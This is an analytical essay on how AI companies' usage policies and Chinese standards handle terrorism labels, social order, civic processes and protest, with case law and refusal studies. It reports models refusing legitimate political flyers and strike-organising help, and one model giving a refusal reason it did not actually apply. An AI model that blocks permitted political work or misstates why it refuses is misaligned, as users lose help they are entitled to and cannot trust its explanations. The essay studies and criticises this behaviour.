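The Act contains no exemption for protest, although some countries' terrorism laws have one.

A 2026 ruling, *R v Head and others*, shows how judges apply the property condition in the Terrorism Act 2000. On 6 August 2024, activists drove a prison van through two fences and a shutter into Elbit's factory in Bristol and spent more than twenty minutes destroying drones and other equipment. Insurers paid out well over £1 million. The activists' lawyers argued that damage to property should meet the condition only if it puts people at risk. Mr Justice Johnson disagreed, because the Act lists damage to property and the other four kinds of action as alternatives. But he also held that "serious" must set a very high threshold in a law about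 terrorism, and that this damage met it.

Five people with hammers and red paint attacked a Barclays branch in Burnley and caused £177,337 of damage. In the Crown Court at Preston's *Ruling on Applicability of Section 69 of the Sentencing Act 2020* (2026), Judge Altham decided that the damage wasn't serious enough for the attack to count as terrorism. He warned other activists not to rely on the figure, since cheaper damage could be serious if it affected infrastructure on which many people depend. If cost alone decided the question, whether an attack counted as terrorism could depend on the type of glass in the windows. The defence had pointed out that the bill was so high partly because the bank had high-security windows, and that ordinary glass might have cost a few thousand pounds.

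Johnson's findings on intimidation are further from ordinary usage. He treated the Bristol defendants as acquitted of violent disorder, which meant that they hadn't, as a group, used or threatened violence that would make a reasonably firm person at the scene fear for their safety. He still found that they had intended to intimidate a section of the public, the staff of Elbit and of businesses linked to it. He saw no contradiction, because this finding concerned the attack's broader effect on everyone who worked for those companies. The same conclusion would be harder to reach under the American definition, which requires a threat of bodily harm.

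Most of the group's actions were much less serious than the one in Bristol. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports that officials had assessed only three out of 385 as terrorism: the Bristol attack, one in Kent in June 2024 and one in Glasgow in 2022. Even that count is open to doubt, because it includes the Glasgow attack and Johnson had seen no evidence that any action before 2024 could have amounted to terrorism.

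### Three courts on one ban

Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the group, challenged the ban, and the High Court ruled it unlawful in February 2026. *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action* (Keenan and Smith, 2026) explains the two reasons. Cooper had relied on the extra powers a ban would give the police to disrupt the group. The judges thought her own published policy didn't allow this, since a ban would give the police those powers against any group she could ban. They also thought the ban was disproportionate because the group's terrorist activity hadn't yet reached the necessary level, scale and persistence. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

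In June, five Court of Appeal judges restored the ban on Palestine Action. They held that the policy didn't limit what Cooper could consider, and that courts should give a Home Secretary wide latitude on national security. They saw the group as an organisation of secret cells whose attacks were becoming more serious. Its manual advised members to use sledgehammers and avoid detection. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Ammori v SSHD* (2026), the group was trying to close down a lawful business "by intimidation, not persuasion".

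Serious damage to property is enough to satisfy the Act, but the judges also relied on the danger to people. They cited the "very real risks of injury" from sledgehammers and violence against guards and police officers in Bristol, where one activist was later convicted of inflicting grievous bodily harm. They also noted that staff in Glasgow had fled from smoke bombs. These facts make a much stronger case for the ban than the cost of the drones. The judges' reliance on them suggests that even lawyers working with a wide definition are uncomfortable calling someone a terrorist for property damage alone.

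The judges accepted that the ban on Palestine Action would have a "chilling effect" on people who support the Palestinian cause and are afraid of breaking the law. They also acknowledged that it was unusual to ban a group whose primary objective was damage to property, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026) notes. A supporter could argue that three attacks out of 385 actions were the isolated acts of a few people. The judges replied that the group had never disowned the three attacks and had praised those who took part. That reply is convincing when applied to the people who ran Palestine Action, but less so when applied to somebody who joined because of the other 382 actions.

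The court drew a weak contrast when it wrote that Palestine Action, unlike the suffragettes, was not "operating transparently in the open". The suffragettes did hold public marches, but in 1913 some of them secretly planted a bomb in a house being built for David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and others burned empty buildings at night. These attacks would probably have met the 2000 Act's definition of terrorism.

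The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved its judgment. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it remains a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison, and displaying an article that suggests support is still punishable by up to six months. The Jewish Chronicle reports more than 3,000 arrests since the ban, including 27 outside the court on the first day of the hearing. According to Keenan and Smith, the charges against people who held up signs will collapse if the Supreme Court finds the ban unlawful.

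### Supporting "terrorism"

Anthropic prohibits promoting terrorism and providing "material support" for organisations or individuals "associated with" it. OpenAI prohibits using its services for "terrorism or violence". Neither policy defines terrorism or names a list of banned groups, so a reviewer has to find the meaning elsewhere.

An AI company could decide which requests to allow by following the law where the user lives. Under this rule, a Londoner could have asked for a placard supporting Palestine Action on 4 July 2025 but not on 5 July, while a user in Dublin could have asked for it on either day. The Supreme Court could change the answer for London again. A company has good reason to follow British law in Britain, where its users risk prison, but a user's risk of arrest is different from a danger that the placard creates.

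Other governments use the label more freely. In 2024, Russia added what it calls the international LGBT movement to its list of terrorists and extremists. A company that followed every government's list would have to treat a leaflet for a gay rights group in Moscow as support for terrorism. If it follows only some governments' lists, it is judging governments and should have a reason for its choice.

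UN Security Council Resolution 1566 (2004) uses a narrower definition of terrorism than current British law. It describes terrorist acts as crimes committed with intent to cause death or serious injury, or to take hostages, in order to terrorise people or compel a government. Damage to property doesn't qualify by itself. Liberty's *Counter-terrorism / Terrorism offences* proposes a definition between the two. It would count damage to property as terrorism only if it created a serious risk to life, safety or national security, or if the attackers used means such as arson or explosives. Under that test, smashing a bank's windows at night wouldn't be terrorism, but hammering an aircraft might still be if the plane was important enough to national security.

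"Material support" is an American legal term. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could ban even training a listed foreign terrorist organisation in peaceful dispute resolution. But the Court stressed that people could still praise such a group independently. British law restricts opinion about banned groups more, because expressing support for one can be an offence if the speaker is reckless about whether this will encourage others to support it. People may still share a banned group's aims. The Court of Appeal distinguished between wanting Elbit to close, a view anyone in Britain may express, and supporting the organisation that tried to close it.

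A chatbot should be able to follow the same distinction. It can summarise the judgments, help a student argue that the ban is wrong, or write a leaflet calling for an end to arms sales. A system that reacts to the group's name might refuse all three. The words "associated with" make this more likely because a reviewer could apply them to anyone arrested for holding a sign. Even a letter to a solicitor might then look like support.

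Both companies' rules on property already allow them to decline a plan for breaking machinery without calling it terrorism. Extending the terrorism rule to *support* affects far more people. In roughly the ten months before Palestine Action was banned, police made 159 arrests in connection with its direct action. In the sixteen months after the ban, they made 3,000 arrests, mostly of people who had sat holding cardboard signs.

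## Social order and civic processes as things to protect

Rules against violence and terrorism protect people and property, but some other rules in AI policies protect order, or institutions such as elections and councils. People can break these other rules without injuring anyone or damaging anything, so their scope depends largely on what the drafters meant by "order" or "civic processes".

### Two findings from 2024

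*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a study by researchers at Stanford, Virginia Tech and other institutions, compared the risks named in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China with those in sixteen policies from nine AI developers. The researchers went through every line by hand, listed each risk and merged those that overlapped. They sorted the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 categories and then into broader groups.

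One of the 45 categories is "Disrupting Social Order", which includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests. Only DeepSeek and Baidu covered it in their policies. They were also the only companies in the sample that officially served mainland China, where the law requires them to prevent such content, so their policies probably reflect Chinese regulation more than the developers' own views. The study warns that covering more risks isn't always better, and describes some of what Chinese regulators require as censorship.

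No company's policy covered another category, "Disempowering Workers". It came from the October 2023 executive order on AI, in which President Biden warned against using AI to undermine workers' rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance of workers or cause "harmful labor-force disruptions". Disruption here means harm to workers, such as mass layoffs, rather than something that people like strikers might cause, as in most of the policies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

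The first finding still mostly holds. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions social order in its current policy. DeepSeek's *Open Platform Terms of Service* prohibit developers from disrupting "the normal order of the internet platform", which refers to a website, not society. But they also forbid breaking any applicable law, and in China that includes laws on social order.

The second finding is now only partly true:

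| Risk to workers in the 2023 order | Anthropic's current policy | OpenAI's current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining workers' rights | Only a general ban on breaking the law | A general ban on interfering with human rights |
| Worsening job quality | A qualified person must review decisions on pay, shifts and discipline | A person must review high-stakes employment decisions |
| Undue surveillance | No tracking without consent; no inferring union membership from biometric data | No unauthorised monitoring; no inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons |
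| Harmful labour-force disruptions | Nothing | Nothing |

Most of these rules protect everyone, including workers, tenants and patients. Neither company names the right to organise. The last row is empty, which is unsurprising because companies that sell automation have a reason not to prohibit replacing workers with it. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce against individual users, because a request to automate an invoice doesn't show whether anyone will lose a job.

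### How China tests for "social stability"

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, ban content that undermines "national unity and social stability". In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published detailed instructions for complying, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "socialist core values", and its eight entries include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the image of the state, and undermining social stability, a term the document doesn't define. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

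Under the 2024 requirements, a provider must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for these risks, including 200 for each risk in the first group, and update it weekly. It must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and put a random 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The provider then writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tests the model on a sample of 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The provider submits the results when it registers the service with the authorities.

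The test for over-refusal is a strength. A chatbot that declined every prompt would get the top grade from AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, but would fail this test. The questions a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't pass by blocking political topics. Its model has to discuss the political system without saying anything an assessor would class as harmful to stability. TC260 also told providers to guide their models towards "positive" content.

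The pass marks are less strict than they look. A provider needs only 50 of its 2,000 test questions to be about the entry that covers separatism, national unity and social stability. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would lose 2.5 percentage points, and could still reach 90%. The refusal test needs only 20 of 500 questions on that entry, so a sample of 300 would contain about twelve:

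$$\frac{300 - 12}{300} = 96\%$$

A model that answered all twelve questions and refused everything else would still pass. But the officials who receive a provider's report can try their own questions, so the provider faces more pressure from them than from the percentages.

China then turned the requirements into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu and DeepSeek are listed among the organisations that helped draft it. The 31 risks now appear in an appendix marked "for reference", whereas the 2024 appendix was "normative", or binding. The new label makes less difference than it might seem, because the main text still requires 90% of a model's answers to be free of the risks in the appendix. The refusal rates, however, have moved from the main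 text to another appendix for reference.

According to its introduction, the standard is mainly for AI services that can shape public opinion or have "social mobilization capabilities", a category that includes any chatbot that could write a strike leaflet.

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates China's generative AI safety standards, concludes in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow them closely. TC260's more recent draft ethical guidelines, whose consultation closed in April 2026, also name "disruption of social order" as one of five main risks of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes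 consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026).

### Is order worth protecting?

Democracies protect public order too. Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state restrict peaceful assembly if the restriction is lawful and "necessary in a democratic society" to protect public order, national security, public safety, public health or morals, or the rights of others. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but hasn't ratified it.

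There are good reasons to put order on that list. On 7 October 1969, Montreal's police went on strike for about sixteen hours. Robbers held up six banks, crowds looted around a hundred shops, and two people died. The looters destroyed public order together, though none did so alone, and it's fair to say this harmed the city beyond the damage to property. People who can't afford private guards have the most to lose when order breaks down.

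An AI company that already prohibits theft, arson and violence doesn't need a separate rule on order to cover Montreal, but those prohibitions don't cover a bank run. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed. Each customer had a right to the money, and many were repeating a warning they had good reason to believe, so a policy that lists only crimes and lies wouldn't cover this kind of damage. But a company worried about bank runs could write a rule specifically about them, and users would learn much more from it than from a rule about order.

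The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on assembly defines public order as the rules that keep society working, or the principles on which society rests, and counts respect for human rights, including peaceful assembly, among them. On this definition, a government can't treat a march as a threat to order just because it is disruptive. The Committee also warns states not to use a vague definition to justify broad restrictions.

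The Chinese list, for example, has separate entries for terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, and false and harmful information. If the entry on social stability adds anything to these, it must cover some content that is peaceful and isn't false, such as an accurate leaflet calling for a strike. The entry may simply overlap with the others, but Chinese courts have used similar wording against labour organisers. In 2016, a court in Guangzhou convicted Zeng Feiyang of gathering a crowd to disturb social order after he had helped shoe-factory workers in a dispute with their employer, and gave him a suspended sentence of three years.

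Vague appeals to order cause trouble in democracies too. In his letter from Birmingham jail, Martin Luther King complained about white moderates who were "more devoted to 'order' than to justice". He said they preferred a negative peace, without tension, to a positive peace with justice. Segregated Birmingham had order in the first sense. A chatbot that protected that kind of order would have refused to help King but accepted the segregation signs in shops that he was protesting against.

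### Anthropic on civic processes

Anthropic's policy protects institutions, though it doesn't mention order. It prohibits using the company's products to "encourage, glorify or facilitate the disruption of electoral or civic processes". The examples are interference with voting systems, vote counting, certification and "any other infrastructure used for voting".

The main uncertainty is whether "civic processes" covers anything besides voting. All the examples concern votes, and the words "any other" imply that everything before them is also voting infrastructure. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) summarizes the rules as bans on deceptive campaigns, fake content, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about voting, and doesn't mention disrupting other civic processes. However, "including" normally introduces a partial list, and "civic"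 would be redundant if it added nothing to "electoral". An ordinary reader would probably call a council meeting or a public inquiry a civic process.

Until 2025, Anthropic banned campaign and lobbying content altogether. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that users had found this too broad because it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The company narrowed the ban to uses that deceive voters or disrupt democratic processes, or that involve voter targeting. Deception is a fairly clear idea, but the update lists disruption beside it as if the two were equally suspect.

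Anthropic also tests its models on these rules with 300 harmful requests, such as one for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as one for civic engagement resources. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. Including legitimate requests is an improvement on AILuminate. But scores this high suggest that most of the requests were easy to classify, unlike a request for help planning to interrupt a council meeting.

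### OpenAI on campaigning and demobilization

OpenAI prohibits "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Without guidance on how to interpret it, the ban on political campaigning would cover nearly every protest leaflet.

OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning narrowly, as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Users may ask for help with speeches, slogans, research and event logistics, but not for mass emails, personalised advertisements or a chatbot that talks to voters. The restrictions apply to everyone, not only to official campaigns.

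This makes the residents' march flyer acceptable if they are marching against a council decision. If they are marching against a ballot measure on the same subject, the flyer is advocacy on that measure, and whether OpenAI allows it depends on whether a flyer for a whole neighbourhood counts as "scaled". The bus drivers can ask for a message to passengers, because a pay dispute involves no candidate, party or ballot.

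The page doesn't define lobbying. In everyday English, nurses who write to a minister about staffing levels are lobbying, and OpenAI presumably doesn't want to stop them.

The list comes under a heading about empowering people. It follows a sentence that bans, among other things, interfering with people's "ability to get an education or access critical services". Read literally, that ban would cover a teachers' strike and the nurses' walkout. The heading and the neighbouring bans on manipulation and deception suggest that OpenAI was thinking of scams and unfair automated decisions instead. As with Anthropic's clause on infrastructure, only the context suggests that strikes are excluded.

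The same sentence bans interfering with people's "exercise of human rights". Protesters could cite this against a government that used ChatGPT to plan the break-up of a peaceful assembly. Drivers held up by a sit-in could cite it too, because they have a right to freedom of movement. A reviewer applying the rule to a blocked road would have to weigh one right against the other, as the judges in Strasbourg did in the case of the Lithuanian farmers.

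### Urging people not to vote

People sometimes boycott an election to avoid giving it legitimacy. In 1984, South Africa's government held elections for two new chambers of parliament, one for Coloured and one for Indian voters, while the Black majority still had no vote. The United Democratic Front, an alliance of anti-apartheid groups, called for a boycott, and most registered voters stayed away.

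Suppose a similar group asks a chatbot for a leaflet. Anthropic prohibits content designed to suppress turnout or discourage legitimate political participation "through deception or intimidation". An honest leaflet uses neither, and it doesn't interfere with voting systems, because every polling station can still open and count the votes it receives. Anthropic's policy therefore allows the leaflet, unless a reviewer treats low turnout as a disruption of the election.

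OpenAI's policy probably doesn't allow the leaflet. The policy bans demobilization, which the company doesn't define, but in the study of elections the word usually means getting people not to vote. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI acts when someone tries to interfere with an election, "discourage participation" or mislead people about where content came from. Discouraging participation is a separate item on that list and doesn't have to involve lying. The policy's ban on demobilization appears in a list with campaigning and lobbying, and OpenAI bans scaled campaigning even when it is honest. This weakens the argument that the leaflet is allowed because the policy introduces the list with a sentence about manipulation and deceit.

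OpenAI has a serious reason for caution. Before the 2016 American election, Russian operatives posing as Black activists told Black voters that neither candidate deserved their vote. Many of the posts contained opinions and no false claims about voting, so a rule against misinformation would not have covered them. But the operatives lied about who they were, which both companies already prohibit. A ban on fake identities would have covered the Russian accounts without affecting the United Democratic Front.

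Abstaining can be a way to defeat a proposal. Italian referendums to repeal a law are valid only if more than half the electorate takes part. In June 2025, Italians voted on five questions, four of them about workers' rights. Politicians in the governing coalition encouraged people to abstain, turnout was about 30%, and all five proposals failed. This was a sensible use of the rules by the proposals' opponents. But a chatbot that followed OpenAI's wording would not have written messages at scale for them, or for the union that wanted people to turn out. It would have written a single speech for the union. Whether it would have written one for the abstainers depends on what "demobilization" means.

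In Hong Kong, publicly encouraging people to boycott an election has been a crime since 2021, punishable by up to three years in prison. A company that applies a broad ban on demobilization (discouraging people from voting) there helps the government suppress calls for a boycott, whether or not it intends to.

### Stopping a meeting and occupying a legislature

The second case is harder to defend. A group asks for a plan to attend a council meeting and shout until the councillors give up. If a council meeting is a civic process, this plainly disrupts it, and Anthropic's clause applies. OpenAI has no rule about disrupting meetings, but it could rely on its rule about human rights, since other residents may have come to speak and would lose their chance. They would have a better complaint than drivers delayed by a march, because the group would be taking away their part in a public decision.

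Heckling a meeting is different from stopping it. In 1968, supporters of a boycott of Californian grapes clapped and shouted for several minutes during a congressman's speech at a Fourth of July celebration, but he was able to finish. The state prosecuted some of them for disturbing a public meeting, and in *In re Kay* (1970) the California Supreme Court overturned their convictions. It held that the offence required people to substantially impair a meeting by deliberately breaking its rules or customs, which depend on the kind of meeting. People can make more noise at an outdoor rally, for example, than at a planning committee. A chatbot could use much the same distinction, helping residents prepare questions, placards and even some booing but declining to help them stop the meeting.

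The term "sit-in at a legislature" could cover several kinds of event. In February 2011, thousands of people occupied the Wisconsin State Capitol for more than two weeks to oppose a bill that removed most collective bargaining rights from public employees. They slept in the corridors while legislators went on debating, and the bill passed. In March 2014, Taiwanese students occupied the debating chamber of their legislature for over three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. A Taipei court later acquitted 22 people over the occupation. On 6 January 2021, a crowd attacked police officers and forced its way into the US Capitol, interrupting the certification of a presidential election.

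Anthropic's clause names certification, so it clearly covers the last of these. If "civic" goes beyond voting, it probably also covers the Taiwanese students, who kept the legislature out of its chamber. The Wisconsin protesters are the most doubtful case, since they were inside the building but did little to stop the process. Fourteen Democratic senators did more by leaving the state to deny the Senate the number of members it needed to vote on the bill, which delayed it for about three weeks. If the clause covers every disruption of a civic process, it would have covered a senator who asked Claude for help finding somewhere to stay out of state.

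OpenAI has no equivalent clause and would have to treat most such sit-ins as illicit activity or a breach of property, terms that are already uncertain. Its ban on election interference would apply to the attack in Washington but not to the other two.

Because Anthropic's clause includes the word "glorify", it also covers people who took no part in a disruption. A Taiwanese student who writes an admiring essay about the 2014 occupation of the legislature is arguably glorifying the disruption of a civic process. Like the ban on promoting violence, the clause has no exception for writing about historical events.

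### An employer's messages against a strike

Now suppose the bus company asks for help sending each of its 200 drivers a personal text message arguing against the strike. This is demobilization in the ordinary sense, since it aims to persuade people not to take part in something. But OpenAI uses the word next to election interference, and its announcements mention it only in connection with elections, so the ban probably doesn't apply to a pay dispute. The messages aren't political campaigning either, because they don't concern a candidate, a party or a ballot measure.

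ChatGPT may therefore write 200 tailored messages for the bus company, but not for a council candidate. The union may use it the same way, so the rule is formally even-handed. But the company already has every driver's phone number, rota and pay record, and decides who gets promoted.

Anthropic's civic-process clause doesn't protect the drivers, because a private pay dispute isn't a civic process. Its clause on discouraging "legitimate political participation" might apply if the drivers were striking against a government policy and the messages were deceptive or intimidating.

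That is a reasonable limit for an employer too. American labour law lets employers argue against unions and strikes as long as their views contain "no threat of reprisal or force or promise of benefit". The bus company could truthfully tell drivers that each day on strike will cost them £120. Saying that it would cut the hours of anyone who joined would be a threat, and both AI companies prohibit intimidation. OpenAI's rule on human rights supports the same limit, since the International Court of Justice has recognised a right to strike under an ILO convention, and threatening someone's hours interferes with that right in a way that an honest argument doesn't.

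The other most relevant rules concern deception and privacy, not elections. Both companies prohibit fake identities, so the bus company may not invent a group of worried drivers who oppose the strike. OpenAI also bans classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and Anthropic bans tracking someone's communications or associations without consent. If the company asked a chatbot to identify likely strikers from drivers' messages so that it could send those drivers a sterner text, it would break these rules even before writing the text.

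## How models respond to requests about protest

Researchers test how models treat requests about protest by sending them many prompts and counting the refusals. Two studies from 2026 come closest to the subject of strikes and protest. In one, researchers asked models for flyers and poems attacking governments. In the other, they asked for help organising lawful strikes, sit-ins and petitions.

### Flyers against ten governments

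In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust but had no part in the research.

The Board wrote seven prompts. Two asked for political criticism, in the form of a flyer for a protest and a satirical limerick. Three demanded a yes or no on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The researchers chose ten places and four targets in each, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and sent every version to every model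 five times in March 2026:

$$7 \times 10 \times 4 \times 10 \times 5 = 14{,}000$$

Technical failures cost them 476 responses, which left 13,524.

Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which the Board calls restrictive, have laws against some criticism of the authorities and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which it calls permissive, have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. Models declined 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The estimate is rough because it compares only ten places, and its confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27.

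The gap appeared only for critical material. Models declined 41% of the opinion questions about each group and more than 90% of the requests involving violence.

Nearly every model declined to write flyers more often than limericks. This matters to organisers, who need flyers, but the result can't show whether the models were avoiding protest or just sincere political argument. Only the flyer prompt mentions a protest, and it asks for serious criticism, whereas the limerick prompt asks for a joke.

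### Which models refused

The averages hide large differences between models. The last column below comes from a separate table in which the Board compares Taiwan with the other four permissive places. Averaging over all five gives a figure that should match the one in the report's text. For Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the table has 25% for Taiwan and 2.6% for the others:

$$\frac{25\% + 4 \times 2.6\%}{5} \approx 7.1\%$$

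| Model | Restrictive places (text) | Permissive places (text) | Permissive places (worked out from the table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given | Not given | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35% | 7% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Not given | Not given | 22.9% |
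| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% | 0.0% |

The text and the table give conflicting results for five models. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer or a limerick, but the table shows it refusing a quarter of those about Taiwan. The most likely explanation is that the table's rows are mislabelled. Swapping the two Gemini rows with the two DeepSeek rows, and the two GPT rows with each other, makes all the figures match the text. The main finding holds either way, because the last column averages 13.6%, close to the 14% in the text.

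If the table's figure for Claude Opus 4.1 is correct, that model produced about 40% of all refusals concerning permissive places. Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. A residents' group that wanted a flyer for its march could therefore have got a very different impression of AI depending on which model it used.

### The reasons models gave

Some refusals contained no explanation, while others contained elaborate ones. Claude Opus 4.1 declined to write a flyer against the Chinese government partly because the flyer might "be inflammatory or escalate tension". DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the danger of inciting discord. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 cited Saudi laws on public discourse and assembly. The researchers sent every request from Australia, where neither country's laws apply.

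The Board warns that the reasons models give for refusing don't reliably explain their behaviour, and its own results include an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey on the grounds that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles, so it did not apply that rule to every country. A user who saw only the Turkish refusal would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

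Concern for the user's safety is a more sympathetic reason. Models told users 232 times that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, and their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Protesting in Riyadh is dangerous, and a warning from a model would help people there. But danger doesn't determine whether there are good reasons to protest, and it is a poor reason to refuse a flyer to someone in Brisbane.

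The Board wants companies to tell users when a refusal results from a law, a policy or government pressure. Companies could do this fairly easily for a filter they installed to comply with a court order. It would be much harder for a tendency the model developed in training, because the company may not know what caused it.

The study has important limits. The researchers wrote only in English and turned off the extra safety filters that the cloud providers offer. They told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, which probably made refusals rarer. The companies have since released newer models. None of the seven prompts mentioned a strike, a union or a plan to break the law, so the study is relevant to the march flyer but barely relevant to the other four test requests.

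### Help with organising a strike

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, did test requests about strikes and sit-ins. They sent 216 political requests to each of ten models. The requests covered 18 topics, with three topics each for strikes, sit-ins, boycotts, petitions, protests and public meetings. For every topic, the researchers varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or to write something alone, whether the user supported or opposed the government's policy, and whether the cities were in China, in a democracy or invented:

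$$18 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 216$$

In a *matched pair*, two requests differ only in the names of the cities and the government. For example, one is about a strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan, and the other is about a strike in Lyon and Marseille. If a model consistently refuses one and helps with the other, the names must be the cause.

| Refusals, in English | About China | About a democracy | About an invented place | Organising others | Writing alone |
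|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

The four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) received 24 requests between them to organise a lawful strike in a democracy and 24 to organise a lawful sit-in there, and they refused none.

The American models were much less helpful about China. They refused about two-thirds of the requests for help organising opposition to the Chinese government's policies, a figure calculated from the published rates. These users described themselves as ordinary citizens and may have been in China, so the models may have been reacting to the danger to them. Even so, people with few legal ways to organise got less help than people with many.

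Among the Chinese models, ByteDance's Doubao refused 61% of the requests about democracies, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi each refused 11% to 13%. Kimi offered a practical framework for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

As a group, the Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise people *in support of* government policy, compared with 24% of requests to write something supportive alone. This difference is hard to explain as simple avoidance of criticism. Liu and colleagues connect it with earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests to write criticism alone.

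When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about democracies shrank from 62 percentage points to 18, partly because the models more often gave evasive or heavily qualified answers instead of refusing. These answers made up 23% of the political responses in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widens the gap to 32 points. A study that counts only outright refusals can therefore make a model look more helpful than it is.

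The strikes in this test are also rather unusual. The user asks "fellow residents" to stop work for a time to show what they think of a government policy, and half of these strikers support the policy. No request involves a union, a pay claim or a picket line. Every request to organise something describes the action as peaceful and lawful and rules out violence and property damage. The people in the sit-ins sit quietly with placards. A model that helped with all of these might still refuse drivers who wanted to stop a city's buses, or campaigners who wanted to block a road.

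### When the user wants to break a rule

The nearest evidence on unlawful protest comes from research on over-refusal, most of which uses requests that only look dangerous. XSTest, for instance, has 250 safe prompts, including one that asks for Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench, a larger test, compared 32 models and found that those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (correlation 0.89). Neither test shows much about how models respond to requests for help with a sit-in on a main road, because the people planning it do intend to break the law.

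Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied such requests in *Blind Refusal*, using a language model to write 1,290 cases in which somebody wants help getting round a rule. In some the rule is fair, but in most there is a good reason not to obey it, because the authority is illegitimate, the rule is unjust or unfairly applied, or the user has a justified exception. The researchers discarded cases in which a reasonable person could have defended the rule as fair, and those in which the method of evasion, such as forgery, would have given a model a separate reason to refuse.

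They then tested 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. The models refused 75.4% of the requests to get round a rule that didn't deserve obedience. They engaged with the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases, so a model could discuss why a rule was unjust and still decline to help break it.

Civil disobedience is one of 13 kinds of justified exception in the study, so its rate could be much higher or lower than the average. The cases also concern evasion, and someone evading a landlord's rule usually hopes that nobody will notice, while Rawls's protesters act openly and accept the penalty. A model might reasonably be more willing to help with evasion than with protest, or the reverse.

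American models refused none of the requests about lawful collective action in democracies, while models in the other study refused three-quarters of the requests to break bad rules. This suggests that models react more strongly to rule-breaking than to strikes or protests as such, but the evidence is weak because the two studies used different models and very different prompts.

### Benchmarks that reward refusal

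Some older tests counted refusals of political requests as successes. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, wrote 5,694 prompts for the risks in the AIR 2024 study, including those under "Disrupting Social Order", a category that three leading benchmarks of the time had left out. A model earned a full point for refusing a prompt, half a point for an ambiguous answer and nothing for helping. Overall refusal rates across 22 models ranged from 15% for Databricks's DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

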